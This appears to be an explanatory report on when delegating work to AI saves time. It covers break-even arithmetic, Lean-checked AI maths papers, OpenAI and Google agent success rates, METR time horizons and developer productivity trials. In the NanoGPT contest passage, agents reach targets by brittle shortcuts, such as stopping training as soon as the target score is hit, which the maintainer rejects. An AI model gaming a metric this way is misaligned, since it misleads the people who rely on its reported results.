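Developers can make an agent more dependable without a better model. The simplest way is to check the result and try again if it is wrong. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and a program catches every failure, then up to three attempts will produce a correct result 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). AI's success with mathematical proofs depends on this kind of checking.

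When an AI retries a task until a checker accepts the result, the checker's errors limit how reliable the accepted work can be. Suppose the AI succeeds on 80 of every 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every good result and one in ten bad ones. It then accepts 80 good results and 2 bad ones, so 2.4% of accepted work is wrong, and more retries can't reduce that. Many checkers are much worse. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did, so most of what it accepted wasn't good enough.

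Retries also don't help with a task the agent fails every time, and METR's data suggest such tasks are common, because repeated runs of the same task often all had the same result. Asking a second copy of the same model to check the work may not help much either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so two agents that each miss 10% of errors could jointly miss far more than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

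Improving the software around a model can greatly improve its results. In *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), a coding agent spent ten rounds rewriting the software that runs a voice assistant, diagnosing the failures in each round and keeping a record of past repairs. One fault was that the assistant passed on an incomplete question when it handed work to another model. The assistant's test score rose by 30.7 points to 85.3, while ten rounds of rewriting without the diagnosis and the record reached only 61.9. These are average scores, so they show that the assistant succeeded more often, but not whether it became more consistent.

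More elaborate software can also make results worse. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents that split up a web search. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the groups. A single agent sees the error message and can try another site, while a group's coordinator receives only its helper's final answer. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files and running code, the models left about 6 points less of the document intact than they did without the tools.

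That was a simple setup, and Microsoft's researchers say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, but they give no figures. The idea is sound where a program can recognise a bad result, such as a ledger whose totals don't balance. A person still has to check a market report, which reduces the time the agent saves.

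## Working out when handing work to AI saves time

Checking AI's work and redoing the jobs it gets wrong take up some of the time it saves. A short calculation with rough values for six quantities shows whether any saving is left. A person can estimate most of these values after giving AI the same kind of job a few times.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a job takes a person *H* minutes by hand. Instructing the AI takes *m* minutes and checking the result takes *c*. The result is usable with probability *p*, and otherwise the person discards it and does the job by hand. With probability *u*, a mistake slips through the check and costs *L* minutes later. Delegating then costs, on average,

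*m* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* + *uL*

That is less than *H* when

*pH* > *m* + *c* + *uL*

The left side is the manual work that the AI saves, and the right side is what it costs to use.

A two-hour job (*H* = 120) might need 10 minutes of instructions and 25 minutes of checking, with a 50% chance of a usable result. Delegating it avoids 60 minutes of work on average and takes 35, so it saves 25 minutes a job even though half the results are unusable. A 3% chance of missing a mistake that wastes 1,200 minutes (20 hours) would add an average of 36 minutes a job, turning the saving into a loss of 11 minutes. The person may not notice the loss for a long time, because such a mistake comes up only about once in 33 jobs.

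People make mistakes by hand too, so *u* should include only the extra ones that come from using AI. The rule also understates the saving when a bad result is worth repairing. If repairs take 40 minutes instead of the 120 needed to start again, the saving before counting missed mistakes rises from 25 minutes to 65.

Another option is to ask the AI again. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a routine in which an expert reviews a model's work, asks for another version if it isn't good enough, and does the job by hand if none of the versions are good enough. They found that this could save time and money. Each new attempt has to pass the same break-even test, but *p* is now the chance of success after a failure. That can be much lower than the original *p*, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time.

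Figures from the same study allow a rough estimate. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. If all of that work were usable, the model would save about 200 minutes a task on average. Grading one comparison took an expert over an hour. If checking the model's work takes as long, at most 140 minutes remain for writing the instructions and fixing any mistakes the check missed. One expert's check may miss a lot, since the experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons.

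### What matters most at each level of use

For lookups, *H* is only a few minutes, so whether AI saves time depends mostly on how long checking takes. Suppose a manager could find a sales figure herself in five minutes. AI takes half a minute to ask, gives the right figure 90% of the time and provides a link she can check in one minute, so she saves three minutes on average. If the link is wrong and she has to search for the figure anyway, checking takes five minutes and she loses one minute on average.

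Writers read their drafts closely anyway, so when AI writes the draft, the time saved depends mostly on how long the draft takes to fix. A mediocre draft that needs 20 minutes of editing can be more useful than an impressive one that makes the wrong argument.

In supervised delegation, checking time limits how much time a better model can save. The table shows the success rate needed to break even on the two-hour job, without accounting for mistakes the checker misses.

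| Checking time | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9% |
| 25 minutes | 29% |
| 60 minutes | 58% |
| 100 minutes | 92% |
| 110 minutes or more | even 100% saves nothing |

In unattended delegation, nobody checks or redoes the AI's work, so checking takes no time but every mistake gets through. Delegating then saves time when *H* > *m* + *uL*, where *u* is now the AI's entire failure rate. The time lost to each mistake, *L*, therefore matters most. If each mistake loses 1,200 minutes, delegating the two-hour job saves time only if the AI fails less than 9.2% of the time.

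Skipping the check has to meet a stricter standard than that. It saves 25 minutes a job, but each bad result then wastes 1,200 minutes instead of the 120 needed to redo the work. If the check would have caught every bad result, skipping it saves time only when the failure rate is below 25/1,080, or about 2.3%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, suggests showing this with about 3/*q* checks in a row that find no mistakes, where *q* is the highest acceptable failure rate. For the two-hour job, that is about 130 checks, which would take six months of working days if a company does the job daily and almost 11 years if it does the job monthly.

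### Mathematics, where a computer can do the checking

AI becomes useful earlier for work that is easy to check, because even a low success rate is then worthwhile. The clearest example is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

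Instructing the AI takes almost no time. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Suppose a solution is worth 1,000 hours of a mathematician's time. At a 9% success rate, each attempt is worth 90 hours on average. If an expert needs 100 hours to check each attempt, handing the work to AI loses time, but if a computer does the checking, it saves many times more time than it takes.

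The computer check uses Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel tests every logical step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, yet the nonprofit that develops Lean confirmed it a day after the announcement. Lean has had bugs, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

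Human checking can be far slower. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Tom Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the tightest way to pack spheres, and still couldn't certify all of it. Translating a proof into Lean also takes work, but AI can now do it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17.

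Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, since nobody can tell which are wrong without reading them.

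That reading takes a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same model wrote both the verified and unverified papers, so a mathematician can rely on some of its results immediately but may need weeks to decide about others.

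Even when a proof is written in Lean, people still have to check that it proves the statement they care about and that the accompanying paper makes the same argument. Lean only confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

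Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers check chip designs in a similar way, and that researchers in France have used the method to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Ordinary programming has automatic tests, which take little effort to run but are weaker. In METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed such tests.

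### Work that only an expert can check

Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. For example, only someone who knows the Portuguese market can tell that a report on it left out the most important competitor, so checking takes up that person's time, which is often the scarcest in the company.

Better AI doesn't necessarily make checking faster. When subtler faults replace obvious ones, as happened with the freelance projects, *p* rises, but each check may take longer or miss more. In the two-hour job, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% saves another 24 minutes, but that saving disappears if checking takes 49 minutes instead of 25.

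The experts may also still be rejecting a lot of the AI's work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported a trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How much time people spend checking

The largest estimate of checking time comes from a Work AI Institute survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, which the institute calls "botsitting". This took up 37% of their time with AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to produce work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work*.

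If the workers hadn't already subtracted the six hours, their real saving is less than five hours a week. Paul Leonardi, one of the study's authors, said most people don't realise how much time they spend getting the savings they report, which suggests that many hadn't subtracted all of it. Both figures are also the workers' own estimates.

The institute's sponsor, Glean, sells AI software for finding and using a company's internal information. It benefits if people believe that AI saves a lot of time or that workers waste time finding the right files for it. The survey's less flattering results are therefore more convincing than its estimate of the hours saved. Workers reported that more than a third of AI sessions failed and needed a restart or major rework, and 41% said they sometimes delivered AI work they couldn't explain.

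People who deliver such work make extra work for someone else. The institute's report describes a junior software engineer who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-written code before going to bed. The code was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to fix it. The junior engineer's own records would still show a large time saving.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict mathematically by giving the worker and the institution separate losses from a failure. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious mistake, and spending 25 minutes checking each draft would catch it. Checking is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than 250 minutes from the mistake. If the institution would lose 1,200 minutes and the worker only 60, the worker saves time by not checking, but the institution loses time.

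*Counting the Bandages* measures the effect of trusting drafts too much, using a review experiment whose instructions set the penalty for a missed defect at 600 minutes. Too much trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where they didn't. A useful check therefore means opening the sources, because rereading a fluent draft is unlikely to reveal a wrong number. The experiment used preset time penalties, so it doesn't show how often office workers skip the check.

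Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to articles that don't exist. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The audit can't prove that AI invented each reference, but the sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Some authors, reviewers and editors are skipping even a check that takes about a minute per reference.

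### The budget at which a person becomes cheaper

The break-even rule treats a job as either done or not done. But some work, such as making a program faster, can always be improved a little more, so you have to decide how much to spend on AI before paying a person instead. METR's expenditure horizon is meant to measure that limit, the budget above which a person is the cheaper choice.

METR estimates that each 1% gain in the NanoGPT contest costs $2,500 when people do the work. At that rate, the $10,000 that each agent could spend would buy about 4% from people, compared with 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8. The agent did better than people at small budgets because it found its first improvements cheaply, but then its progress slowed. Running it again wouldn't double the gain, because the first run would already have found the improvements within its reach. METR (2026) compares the agents to apple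 pickers who can reach only some of the fruit.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR's own figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Increasing the assumed cost from $2,500 to $10,000 raises both horizons about fourfold. METR's main estimate may well be too low, because it leaves out some of the time contestants spent thinking and the earlier research they drew on.

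A person still had to check the work, even though a clock measures the result. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others as brittle, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target. The horizons in the table include these rejected gains.

A company should also switch to a person before it reaches the horizon. It makes sense to switch when the next dollar buys more improvement from a person than from the agent, even if the agent is still ahead in total. METR calls the money saved by then the "cost saving", which is smaller than the horizon.

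These first results cover agents working alone, and they are already old. The Decoder pointed out that METR hadn't tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all of which were available by late July 2026. A newer model that only wasted less money on experiments would do slightly better, because the older agents had mostly run out of good ideas. To raise the horizon substantially, a model would have to find kinds of improvement that the older agents missed.

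### Falling prices

The lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

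The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

The longest tasks can get more expensive even as a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Ord warns that if the cost of the leading agents grows faster than their time horizons, they will become less competitive with people, even as the time horizons on METR's chart keep rising. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found little sign of this. When it capped agents' cost relative to a person's, time horizons still doubled about every three months. But among tasks of the same length, agents may succeed mostly on the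 cheaper ones, which would make them look more affordable than they are.

For a single office job, the price of AI may hardly matter. Suppose the two-hour job uses $5 of AI, and the person who instructs and checks the AI earns $60 an hour. Her 35 minutes cost $35, so one attempt costs $40 in total. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, the attempt still costs about $35.40, less than 12% cheaper. For a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, the same budget would then buy 13 times as many attempts.

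## Comparing test scores with records of real use

Whether handing work to AI saves time depends heavily on how often the result is usable, and a benchmark can only measure that on somebody else's tasks. A company whose staff already use agents can measure it on its own work, because the software logs every session, including the request, the agent's commands and anything the person typed along the way. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates from their own staff's use of agents, and these were far lower than the benchmarks suggested.

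### Turning session logs into a success rate

A large company has too many sessions for people to read, so a model reads and classifies them. OpenAI uses an agent for this. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run slowed down. The agent blames a faulty disk, the engineer replies that it looked at the wrong machine, and the agent then finds the real cause. The classifier might estimate that the job would have taken a person three hours, count it as a success and record one intervention. The company then groups tasks by estimated length and calculates the share of each group that succeeded, with and without help.

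The time estimates are rough. When Epoch AI had three leading models estimate how long changes to a software project would take a person, the highest estimate for the median change was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models ranked the changes by size in largely the same order. If a classifier doubles every estimate, it doubles every time horizon the company calculates. Random errors put some easy half-hour jobs among the three-hour ones and some hard jobs among the short ones, so success seems to fall less steeply with length than it really does.

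It is easy to judge the outcome of a task if a program ran or crashed, but hard if the task was to suggest an experiment. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which can bias the result. If 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeeded, and only 10 of another 50 with an unclear outcome did, the published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate would be 56 out of 150, or 37%. The bias could also go the other way. Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet are another problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can still need a lot of correction.

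Interventions are hard to count too. An engineer may send a new message to correct the agent, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. If she fixes the last part by hand without telling the agent, the log records an unaided success.

### OpenAI's results from March to October

In its November report, OpenAI estimates the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI had said that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims can be true, since a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail most that take half a day.

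The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 1 August to 18 October as the period for this comparison. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

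| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents did best at reading and reporting, and worst at building things that have to work inside a large existing system. On benchmarks, coding is usually a strength. But a coding benchmark supplies a clear problem and a test for the answer, while code that serves a model to millions of people has to work with a lot of other software.

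These rates count every task that needed help as a failure, which is right for unattended delegation but too strict for supervised delegation. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so the total success rate was more than double the unaided rate. If the same ratio held in March, when the unaided rate was 13%, agents and people together completed more than 26% of these tasks. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

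A correction may take the engineer a minute, or an hour of reading to find out what went wrong. A company using the break-even rule should therefore record how long interventions take as well as how many there are.

### Google's records and the Codex repository

Google's figures come from a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, released in October 2026. It includes a chart of success by task length, like OpenAI's, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's research, but that people remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

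AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), also on iXBT. Google also counted the pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that staff delegated entirely to an agent, with no human editing. Their share was 7.5% in April and 11.9% in September. People still had to edit the other 88% or so, and they review every change before release. The 75% mostly measures drafting, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of delegation, which the 11.9% is closer to.

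Anthropic's measure falls between the two. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take people, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. The 26% is therefore a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks staff chose to give to agents, so the two figures can't be compared.

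Outsiders can study finished work when a company publishes its code. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, and Epoch AI examined the 7,524 changes that Codex's developers accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer who already knew the code and worked without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each working day of 41 core contributors.

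| Quarter | Working days studied | Over 12 hours of estimated work | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

How strongly the last column shows AI's help depends a lot on the estimates. No engineer can do more than 24 hours of work in a day alone, but if the estimates are 2.5 times too high, 24 hours of work is really 9.6, a long but ordinary day. The increase since 2025 is more convincing than the level, because a constant error would affect every quarter, but the 2.0% at the start is only two days out of 101.

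Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less, or built it differently, rather than spend 30 hours on a feature barely worth six. The study also covers only accepted changes, so it gives no success rate. An agent could have failed four times before producing an accepted version.

### A gap of more than thirty times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates from company records that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools were faulty.

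For comparison, he estimated the 80% time horizons that such capable models would have on METR's benchmark. He used their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its own. These are extrapolations, but METR's measured 80% horizon for the older Claude Mythos Preview, four hours, is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

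Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Readers can roughly check this from the two published ranges.

The calculation uses the same kind of curve as METR's and converts each success rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours, a fall of 0.46 for one doubling of length. If they rise by the same amount each time the length halves, they reach 0 (50% success) after about a third of a halving, at 2.2 hours, and 1.39 (80% success) after 3.4 halvings, at 16 minutes. In March, the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, a steeper fall of 0.69.

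| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Estimated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November report, but still fast. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, and at that pace it would take more than a year and a half to double. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This made the line flatter, so task length has to be halved more times to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

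The 80% estimates are much less certain, because they lie far outside the published ranges. The shortest task in those ranges takes two hours, so the calculation assumes that the line stays straight down to a quarter of an hour. March's 50% horizon is also outside the ranges, though not as far. Small errors also have a large effect on the 80% estimates. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be less than 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

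The classifier's mistakes also matter more at high success rates. Suppose it marks one in ten good results as failures and one in twenty bad results as successes. Agents that really succeed 80% of the time would then appear to succeed 73% of the time. October's line reaches 73% at about 30 minutes, so the true 80% point would be there rather than at 16 minutes.

The results for shorter tasks still suggest that the 80% horizon is about right. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, and it would be lower without his upward adjustment. The 9-minute estimate for Google comes from separate records. Answering a technical question is presumably a short task in most cases, and agents succeeded 72% of the time, the rate the line predicts for tasks of about half an hour. Agents did not reach 80% in any of the eight kinds of work in OpenAI's breakdown. So there is decent evidence that the 80%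 horizon in these companies is well under an hour, but very little evidence of how fast it is growing.

### Experts who work faster than METR's testers

Part of the gap may arise because the test scores and the usage records count different people's working time. METR times newcomers, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates a specialist's working time, a job that it puts at 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to about 4-fold at Google.

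Ten is the top of the range, and the correction applies only to the extent that the classifier estimates the time for an engineer who already knows the code. Epoch AI's instructions for the Codex study specified such an engineer. A classifier told only to estimate "human time" might give the time for someone closer to METR's testers, in which case the correction would remove little of the gap.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. METR's longest horizon in November, 27 hours, is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's records, so a tenfold difference in working speed would explain nearly all of the gap. This suggests that METR's 50% horizons may be a fair guide to real work once a company converts them into its own specialists' time, but its 80% horizons are still too optimistic. The remaining gap probably has other causes, including vague requests and faults that automatic tests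 miss.

### Staff who hand over harder tasks

People also change what they ask for as agents improve, which can hide progress. Suppose OpenAI's researchers gave agents 100 routine two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and the agents completed 30. In October, the agents completed 70 of the same tasks, so the researchers added 100 harder tasks of the same length, and the agents completed 22 of those. The success rate would then be 92 out of 200, or 46%, so it would seem to have risen by 16 points, although it rose by 40 points on the original tasks.

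OpenAI's September report gives this reply some support, since it found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the effect, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another. The change could also affect short tasks in particular, because once agents can handle a whole experiment, researchers have less reason to ask for its easy ten-minute steps one at a time. The short requests that remain may be the awkward ones, which would hold down the 80% horizon even as the agents improved.

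But people also learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't improved. OpenAI warns that its figures may reflect changes in what researchers delegate as well as better models, and The Rundown AI lists better choices about what to delegate as a possible cause of the rise. The records don't show how much each contributed, but a company could find out by saving a sample of old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running each new model on it.

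The tasks people choose to delegate affect the success rate as well as its trend. People tend to delegate what they expect agents to finish, so the success rate across everything a researcher does would very likely be lower than 46%.

### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite a success rate below half. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. On average, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak. With several agents at work, a researcher loses only the time it takes to instruct an agent and notice that it failed, as long as the failure is obvious.

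OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). These were hypothetical choices by people who build the product and don't pay for it. But in interviews, some researchers said that agents lacked judgement about research and that they had to read the agents' "AI slop" closely before using it in anything larger.

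## Measuring productivity in trials, companies and the economy

How much OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their agents depends on how much they believe the agents help, and people are poor judges of that. Nobody does the same job twice from scratch, once with AI and once without, so someone who says AI saved her two hours is guessing how long the work would have taken without it. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead, because the keenest users may already have been the fastest workers.

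A randomised trial avoids both problems. Researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, and measure the results. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything except AI use, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

### Sixteen developers who felt faster and were slower

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code.

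Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Developers could use any AI tools on 136 tasks and none on the other 110, and they recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

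| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The margin of error on the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI didn't save these developers close to 20% of their time, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much AI slowed them down. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI, even after weeks of using it.

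Screen recordings suggest why AI slowed the developers down. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Under the break-even rule, AI could save little time on these jobs because they took little time by hand and its work was often unusable.

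Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. It now mainly applies to early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of less than an hour. The misjudgement is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which have grown much larger since.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about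 the trial.

### A repeat that developers didn't want to join

In METR's second trial, which started in August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. According to METR's February 2026 update, tasks took the original developers 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped.

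METR thinks AI probably helped more than that, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

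Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, so it saves 21.5% overall. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

The pay may have made this worse, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. Tasks were also hard to time because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates savings of between 5% and 25%, depending on the developers, the tasks and the assumptions made about the missing ones. Its overall estimate of 20% uses assumptions that the author deliberately chose to favour large gains.

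METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning each developer to use AI on either all of their tasks or none. The second change would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it might discourage even more of them from joining. As AI improves, it becomes harder to run trials that ask people to work without it, so there may never be a clean measurement of how the best agents affect the productivity of their most enthusiastic users.

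### Who gained in other trials

Most trials from the same period found that AI helped. The table shows results from *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), along with the time saving from Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment.

| Work | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 14–15% higher productivity | Novices, at 34% |
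| Professional writing | 40% less time | Less skilled writers |
| One set programming task | 56% less time | Less experienced programmers |
| Programming at three companies | 26% more output | Junior developers |

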